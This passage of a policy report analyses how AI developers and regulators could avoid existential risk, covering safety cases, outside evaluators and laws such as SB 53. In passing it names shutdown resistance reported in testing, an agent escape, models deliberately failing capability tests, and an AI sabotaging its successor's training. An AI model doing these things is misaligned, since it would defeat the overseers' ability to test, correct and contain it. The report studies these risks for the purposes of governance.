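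### Screening for a pathway

Most of what a developer does, such as repairing its billing system, could not plausibly end humanity, so the screen has to be quick. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, provides a convenient set of questions. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, the assessment examined the agents' means (what harm they could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity. If informed people can rule out any one of these for an action, they have ruled out that route to catastrophe. When the danger is human misuse, someone already has the motive, so the screen has to rely on means and opportunity.

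Anthropic's policy similarly has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are autonomous and deceptive enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and greatly raises the chance of a later global disaster. This threshold describes a pathway, though the policy doesn't call it one, and it allows for a delay between the sabotage and the disaster. For example, an AI system that quietly altered its successor's training might do no visible harm for a year.

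This kind of screen misses whatever its users fail to imagine. A developer can reduce that problem by letting any employee propose a pathway, anonymously if necessary, and requiring a written answer. Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches of its policy, and staff can choose who receives them.

### Who has to prove what?

The evidence about an action that has failed the screen will often be unclear. The action then goes ahead if objectors have to show that it is dangerous, but is put on hold if the project's backers have to show that it is safe.

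METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found its argument about automated research inadequate, but did not show that the models were dangerous. Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Anthropic could carry on, as it did, if the burden of proof was on objectors, but a rule that put the burden on backers would have required it to repair the argument before relying on the models any further.

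In November METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. The earlier models were presumably no more dangerous, so a halt in the spring would probably have delayed useful work without preventing a disaster. Anyone who puts the burden of proof on backers has to accept some such delays. They do much less harm than a permanent loss, but they would soon become intolerable if a mere suspicion were enough to halt work.

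It is sensible to ask objectors only to describe a credible pathway to existential catastrophe, and then to require backers to show that the risk along it is small enough. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and reduced the risks from misaligned goals. But Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, while admitting that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. A developer that applied the avoidance rule would do this routinely, since it would treat any threshold it could not rule out as crossed.

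### What a safety case can show

Backers of the rule usually propose using a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically use. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the harm. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from doing the harm even if it could. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try.

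Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which is an inability argument. It also claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

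This structure has real advantages. A critic can attack one claim without having to dispute the whole report, and the company has to state its assumptions. But the claims are in words, and ordinary meanings of those words are compatible with very different risks. Suppose a disaster requires all three protections to fail, and the failures are independent. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the covert abilities, a 2% chance that it has the hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, the risk is

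0.10 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0008,

or 1 in 1,250. Someone else might use "unlikely" for 2% and "very unlikely" for 0.1%. With the same 40%, the risk is then 1 in 125,000. These percentages are invented, but both sets fit the words fairly well, and the results are a hundredfold apart. One is close to the risk in the research handover, and the other is below 1 in 100,000.

A developer making a safety case against extinction has no past cases to draw on, so it has to argue from lesser failures and from tests. Anthropic lists several ways its own argument could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. If they do recognize tests more often, that would weaken both the inability and the alignment arguments, so multiplying the three probabilities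 would understate the risk.

One of the eight claims is that the company's list of threats is sufficient. It is hard to see what evidence could establish this, since a threat that nobody has listed could refute it.

Safeguards that exist on paper may also not be working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous uses. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons. A developer who wrote a control argument during those months would have relied on incomplete protection.

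The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment argument. A model may well find mistakes that people miss, but a favorable review from the system being assessed should count for little. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and it calls for very high standards of proof in that situation.

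A safety case is more useful for finding a reason to stop than for certifying a tiny risk, because a reviewer can refuse approval over one bad claim but can't conclude from several good ones that the risk is as low as 1 in 10 billion.

### Alternatives, approval and review

If the backers cannot show that the risk is below the limit, they have to look for a safer way to reach the same goal. How they define that goal matters, as it did in the dispute over "whenever possible". A team that describes its goal as "let the model run our research by March" has already excluded every alternative. It would be fairer for the team to write down the benefit it wants and for people outside the project to list the ways to get it, including narrower systems and a later date. The team should then estimate the risk of each option in the same way, since a safer alternative may still be too dangerous.

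Someone then has to approve the action, and the risk of wrongly approving a dangerous project depends heavily on how many people must agree. Suppose a project is too dangerous, and each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of missing this. If any one of them can approve it, the chance that it goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. If all three must agree, the chance is 0.1^3, or 1 in 1,000. But if each reviewer also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe project, requiring unanimity will block about 27% of safe projects. That would be absurd for most business decisions, but it is justified here because a team can improve a wrongly rejected project and submit it again, while nobody can correct a wrong approval that ends in extinction.

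Reviewers who read the same report and depend on the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so adding them helps less than this arithmetic implies. At least one reviewer should have nothing to gain from approval and be free to examine the underlying evidence.

The record should contain the pathway, the estimate with its range, the alternatives and why the developer rejected them, any dissent, and the evidence that would change the decision. Staff should write it before the developer acts, because people remember their doubts differently once something has gone well. Approvals should also expire. When AISI gave agents internet access with safeguards off, it relied on a trade-off that had been acceptable for weaker models. An approval that lapsed with each stronger model would have required AISI to reconsider before the July test.

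### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that covers some of these steps. This report compares Anthropic's version in force since July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. It does not cover any later changes by OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
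|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk tolerance | No probability; recommends a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained | No probability; safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | No probability; the company must judge its safety case adequate |
| Internal use | Covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Covers significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities |
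| Conditions for halting | Delays in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise at the company's discretion | Halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment past a capability threshold until a company body accepts the safety case |
| Outside review | Required for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models, or if its trust asks | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion |

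None of the three states what probability of catastrophe it would accept. They also address different harms. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity could survive harm on that scale. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so the term covers both existential and lesser risks. A developer applying the avoidance rule would have to separate the two, because a presumption strong enough for extinction risks would be too strict for many recoverable harms.

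OpenAI set the clearest condition for halting, since it did not depend on what competitors do. Elsewhere, its framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Outside the situations in its appendix, it now promises that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, a promise it could keep by considering a pause and deciding against it.

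Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies' risk management, criticized this kind of wording across the industry in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the passages it was based on and suggestions for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

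All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Governance was also weak. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who could veto a decision.

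A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. That company would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analyzing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a risk tolerance. A developer cannot apply the avoidance rule just by copying its competitors, because none of them analyzes and evaluates risk well.

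The scores measure what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do, so a cautious company with a short document would score badly. The reviewers checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Anthropic's 34% predates its February rewrite, which removed a commitment that the method would have rewarded and added risk reports and outside review, so the score doesn't apply to the current policy.

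### Evaluators inside the company

Among public documents, Anthropic's risk reports come closest to the record the procedure requires. The August report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. The company must assess the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks the model adds little to the danger from everyone else's models. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public version.

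They are still the company's own account. Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators to make such accounts easier to check. These are outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use and talk to staff. The idea comes from banking, where some regulators station supervisors inside the largest banks.

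On September 18, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to pay them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has some interest in powerful models reaching the market.

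METR is better placed to be blunt. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The White House accord on superintelligence, which Anthropic signed, also commits companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

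The most substantial result so far comes from a separate METR assessment, which began before that announcement. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and test scores. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

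METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. A developer needs this kind of information before it lets AI do more of its research, and outsiders could not have produced it from public models alone.

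But outsiders cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason under the avoidance rule, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous, but it would also be convenient for a company with commercial secrets. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

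For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Its power to redact seems to be narrower with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. How narrow those categories are in practice will become clear only when METR publishes work done under the new terms.

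### Can an outsider stop anything?

An embedded evaluator at Anthropic can report an action but has no stated power to stop it. Amodei gives evaluators the job of checking that the company keeps its commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models and training processes are aligned. METR can publish over Anthropic's objections, but it cannot veto what Anthropic builds. The comparison with banking is therefore weaker than it sounds, because bank supervisors work for authorities that can order a bank to stop.

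Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They approve the risk report and any plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust have to approve only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role. Otherwise, nobody outside management has a formal way to block the decision, even if they think the absolute risk is too high.

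Outside review of a risk report is not always required either. Anthropic must get one if the report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research. The company disclosed in November that it had met this threshold, but it based that conclusion on overall progress and expected future models. Whether the next report, due by mid-February 2027, must go to outside reviewers may therefore depend on how Anthropic applies its own definition. The trust could settle this by requesting a review.

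The power to report is still worth having, because publicity can embarrass a company, alarm its investors and prompt employees to object. METR's findings also gave critics something specific to demand. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should want to see the full report and should subpoena Anthropic. But such reports usually appear after the action. METR published its review of the July models in November, when Anthropic had already moved on to newer ones. A report that late can help correct a company's habits, but it can't prevent an irreversible mistake that has already been made.

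A developer could close part of this gap by contract, without waiting for a law. It could give its evaluators the right to pause a covered action for a fixed period, say 30 days, during which the board would have to answer their objections in writing. The company would risk only a delay, not a permanent block. The evaluators would have to use the power sparingly, because the company could end the arrangement if it tired of frivolous holds. The company's ability to do so is also the main weakness of any veto it grants voluntarily.

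### The research handover, step by step

The developer in the earlier example wants to let a model run most of its AI research, and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of unrecoverable loss of control even with every standard precaution in place. Suppose the developer has promised not to take any single action with a risk above 1 in 100,000.

The action is on the list because it is internal use for AI research. It also fails the screen, because the model would have the means and opportunity to alter its successor's training, and nobody can yet rule out a motive. The backers then have to show that the risk is below the limit, but their own estimate is 100 times the limit. Allowing for a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 1 in 20 risk if it is, raises the estimate to about 0.35%. Both figures are far too high, so the difference between them does not matter at this step.

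The developer next considers keeping people in charge of choosing the experiments. Suppose this halves the speed of the research and cuts the risk to 1 in 20,000. This option is much safer, but the risk is still five times the limit, so the developer has to restrict the model further or wait. If there were no competitors, the procedure would end here. The developer would refuse to go ahead, and the staff would go back to work on the safeguards.

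Two honest teams could disagree even before this point. At the screening step, one might argue that the model has failed every test of covert ability and so lacks the means. The other might reply that a model with such abilities could fail the tests deliberately. People can also interpret the same threshold differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review, which covered the July models, METR said only that a crossing was plausible.

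The disagreement becomes harder to settle once the developer uses the exception for competitors. Suppose its offers of a joint stop have failed, and both teams accept that if it keeps people in charge, a careless rival will take the lead and add 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. Keeping people in charge then carries a risk of about 0.205%, including the developer's own 1 in 20,000. The team that trusts the original analysis considers the handover safer, because it estimates that risk at 0.1%. Allowing a 5% chance of error raises the other team's estimate to 0.35%, so that team considers it safer to keep people in charge.

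With 8 billion people alive, refusing the handover would lead to about 8 million more expected deaths if the first team is right, and approving it would lead to about 11 million more if the second team is right. Under the presumption against existential risk, the handover has to wait until independent reviewers accept the backers' case, though the first team can fairly object that waiting is dangerous too. The reviewers can at least see from the written record that the teams dispute only one figure, the chance that the analysis is wrong. The handover is safer only if that chance is below about 2%.

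## How could a regulator enforce the rule?

A developer can take away outside reviewers' power to block a research handover unless a government grants them that power by law. Laws on dangerous activities usually take one of four forms, and each would apply to the handover differently.

| Legal form | What the developer must do | What happens to a handover with a 1 in 1,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | It goes ahead, with a report |
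| Duty of reasonable care | Take the precautions a sensible developer would take, or pay for the harm | It goes ahead if the developer expects a court to accept its precautions |
| Approval before acting | Convince an official or a licensed reviewer that the risk is low enough | It waits until the reviewer is satisfied |
| Prohibition | Refrain, whatever its evidence | It never starts |

Requiring approval before acting comes closest to the avoidance rule when the rule is read as a strong presumption. The developer has to make its case in advance, to someone who gains nothing by agreeing. Prohibition corresponds to the absolute version of the rule. It is harder to argue for exceptions to a prohibition, but it forbids even an action that would lower the total risk. A duty of reasonable care is roughly research-level caution enforced by courts. A duty to disclose, which is what most existing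 AI law imposes, does not restrict the action at all.

### What current law requires

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, no official can stop a training run or a release, but developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material," reaches the law's threshold for casualties or damage, and would result from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

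SB 53 can still restrain a developer indirectly. A large developer has to follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework contains a promise to halt, breaking the promise is illegal. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both in February when it withdrew its pledge to pause. So SB 53 would enforce the avoidance rule against a company only while the company kept the rule in its framework.

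New York came closer to limiting the action itself. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, which removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). That bill would also have forbidden releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

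Even the original New York ban was weaker than the avoidance rule. A court might have judged a risk reasonable because the benefits were large. The ban also covered only deployment, so a developer could have trained and kept a dangerous model.

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York acts as transparency legislation, which he says requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents.

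The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can therefore forbid an action, which none of the American transparency laws lets an official do. But this power applies to models on the European market, so a developer that used a model only for its own research in California would be largely out of reach.

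In March 2025, Druzin and colleagues complained that the AI Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. That July, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists loss of control among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. As written, this promise is very close to the avoidance rule, and it covers development as well as release. Its weaknesses are that each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", although it has to show them to the Commission, and that signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

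### A warning for shareholders

Disclosure protects people who can act on what they read. A patient who dislikes the listed side effects can refuse the drug. In Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, the readers of the warning and the people exposed to the danger were different groups.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Its prospectus included about 90 pages of risk factors. In one of them, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". DMNews points out that this is a conditional warning, not a forecast. In the same part of the prospectus, Anthropic reports that its models had shown "attempts to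 resist shutdown" in testing.

Anthropic had to print the warning because American securities law requires companies to tell buyers of their shares what could go wrong. A buyer who found it alarming could decline to buy the shares, but that would not reduce his risk of extinction. Everyone else faced the same risk, and the law did not require the company to warn them or give them a say.

The warning couldn't do much to the share price either. Investors pay less for shares in a company that might go bankrupt because they can put their money somewhere safer. If everyone is dead, every other investment is worthless too, so a selfish investor has little reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares because of that risk. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

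Disclosure laws were easier to justify a few years ago. Amodei argues that legislators writing detailed rules in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take. Requiring transparency first would produce the evidence for better laws later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough that it is "time to go beyond transparency". His original plan suited dangers that cause small accidents before large ones, but an existential danger might not.

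### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred promises to laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

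1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

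The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as complete (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

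Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

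The outside auditor and the board committee improve on what most companies had promised in their frameworks. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and in the research handover every control could do so while the residual risk of 1 in 1,000 remained. None of the four layers specifies when a company has to stop, so if Congress made the accord law word for word, it would be enforcing research-level caution.

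### Damages after the event

Companies already have a duty of reasonable care under tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. Amodei wants any federal AI law to leave this duty intact, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing it had complied with the AI rules. He doesn't believe liability alone is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, calling liability a vital tool but saying its incentives "do not line up" with the danger.

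Liability most obviously fails to align a company's interests with the public's in the case of extinction, because there would be no plaintiff, no court and nobody to pay. Even if the courts survived a disaster, a company could lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion, about the valuation that Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed toward, takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone. If each of 8 billion lives is worth the $10 million that economists use for Americans, the total harm would be $80 quadrillion and the expected harm $80 trillion. The company's own expected loss would be at most a thousandth of $2 trillion, or $2 billion. A purely selfish company would therefore count only one forty-thousandth of the expected harm.

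"Reasonable" is also a vague standard. Judges usually clarify such standards by deciding many cases about past accidents, which is how drivers know roughly what careful driving is. For the worst AI risks, this would be too late, because the accidents would have to happen before courts could define the standard.

Compulsory insurance might help with smaller disasters. An insurer would inspect a developer before quoting a price, and could refuse to cover one that ran agents with internet access and no working monitor. Carelessness would then cost the developer money before anything went wrong. But insurers set prices from past claims, and they limit what they will pay. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, yet Congress capped their liability because insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurers would also have no financial reason to guard against extinction, since nobody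 would be left to make a claim.

A penalty for near misses looks more promising, because the company would still exist to pay it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed such a penalty in the form of punitive damages. When a company causes a modest, compensable harm in a way that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would make it pay for the risk of that catastrophe as well as for the actual harm. Suppose that one in a million escapes like OpenAI's in July would end in extinction. On the figures above, the expected harm from each escape is $80 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic raised from its share sale. OpenAI would presumably have examined the June 27 alert more carefully if ignoring it could have cost that much.

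The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and a court would have no good way to replace it. Fines that large would also give companies a strong reason to hide their near misses, which regulators need to hear about. A legislature could weaken that incentive by setting a moderate penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly and a ruinous one for those it conceals, and by rewarding employees who expose concealed incidents. Such penalties would make companies more careful, but each company would still decide whether to run the risk.

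### Approval on the model of aviation

In a June essay, Amodei proposes something much closer to the avoidance rule, comparing frontier models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified them. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model with unacceptable risks, or reverse its release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

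In November he extended this. His five principles for legislation, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them, are:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, with a government power to block;
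- evaluators inside every frontier company, with access much like an employee's;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement;
- some control over how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The most important change since June is that the power to block would now cover internal training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Otherwise, a regulator could not block the research handover, since the company need not release anything. The broader power would let officials stop four of the five kinds of irreversible action that a developer would have to review. They could address the fifth, the hazardous test, through the conditions of their approval for training.

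The proposal doesn't define "unacceptable risk", just as the avoidance rule doesn't define "appreciable". A statute could leave the definition to the regulator, which would set a limit and divide it among companies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that any wording would avoid contested judgment calls, given the current state of risk assessment. He still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts companies even less than he trusts the government to weigh the risks and benefits of their work in the public's interest.

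If the burden of proof is on the applicant, the regulator doesn't need a better risk estimate than the company's. It needs only to find a claim that the evidence doesn't support, as METR did with Anthropic's February report. Drug regulators similarly refuse medicines for lack of evidence, without proving that they are harmful. This answers skeptics who ask how officials could judge a 1 in 1,000 estimate when the company's own scientists cannot.

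Even a mediocre regulator can do some good if its only power is to block projects. If a company wrongly approves one dangerous project in five, and the regulator misses half of those, one dangerous project in ten goes ahead. The regulator makes things worse mainly if it blocks safe projects, or if the company becomes less careful because it expects the regulator to catch its mistakes.

Capture is a more serious objection, because the regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. Amodei is proposing rules for his own industry, and Anthropic plans to spend substantial money backing its proposals. Sacks has long accused the company of using safety fears for political advantage. Other companies have more traditional influence. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

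The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators worldwide then grounded the plane until Boeing fixed it. Amodei's private testers could face the same pressure as Boeing's certifiers if developers chose and paid them, since a tester known for refusals would lose customers. The regulator could instead assign the testers itself and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also publish its reasons for each approval, leaving out dangerous details, so that outsiders could see whether it ever refused anyone.

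Licensing can also protect large companies from small competitors that cannot afford the process. A threshold of computing power would exempt most small companies, but a dangerous model trained with little computing power could fall below it. For existential risks, the regulator would also have to test models' abilities, even if this reduced competition somewhat.

Mowshowitz supports several of these measures but objects to the theory behind them, which he describes as reducing AI risk to an acceptable level through "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution. A regulator that approves any model meeting the best current practice will approve superintelligence even if that practice is inadequate for it. An aviation regulator can rely on best practice because most aircraft built that way have flown safely for decades. Amodei himself expects that the most powerful systems may come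 to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes, and that governments may then need harsher measures, though he doesn't think they should adopt them yet.

### A speed limit

The speed limit, the most specific of the five principles, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. Lifland quotes a proposed initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 78 days, so the proposed period would give outsiders just about enough time to examine a model before the company used it to develop its successor.

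The waits would probably slow AI progress by less than their combined length. On Häggström's assumption of six more generations before self-improving models become dangerous, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Lifland's model gives a much shorter delay. If the rule took effect in January 2027, he estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland's delays are presumably so much shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited for the new one.

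Lifland also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The proposal mentions only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could comply without waiting by improving its models in many steps, none of them significant. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a full waiting period.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the clock to start only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports his reasoning that releasing a model is much less dangerous than letting it improve its successor, so a developer who doesn't dare release a model should certainly not use it that way. Patel's rule would stop companies from using models that nobody outside has seen. But it could tempt a company to release a model early to start the clock, and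 a model that helps people build biological weapons might do most of its damage through release. The rule would work best if the regulator also had to approve the release.

A waiting period also ends automatically, whatever the evaluators have found. Under the avoidance rule, the wait would have to last until someone had shown that the risk was acceptable, which would make it prior approval with a minimum review time.

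The fifth principle, controlling the pace of the whole industry, is the vaguest. Pacing is popular because AI is moving so fast, but it is hard to put into practice because, as Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "no one knows what that means". He warns that unless somebody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed version later, probably in a hurry. Lifland favors a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could measure that without judging whether a model is safe, which nobody can yet do reliably. But a cap restrains safe and dangerous research alike, and an efficient company could still make dangerous progress under it.

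Congress might consider some of this in 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, so a bill would need enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier risks, though he would let Congress overrule states on ordinary matters such as labeling AI content.

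### A ban on superintelligence

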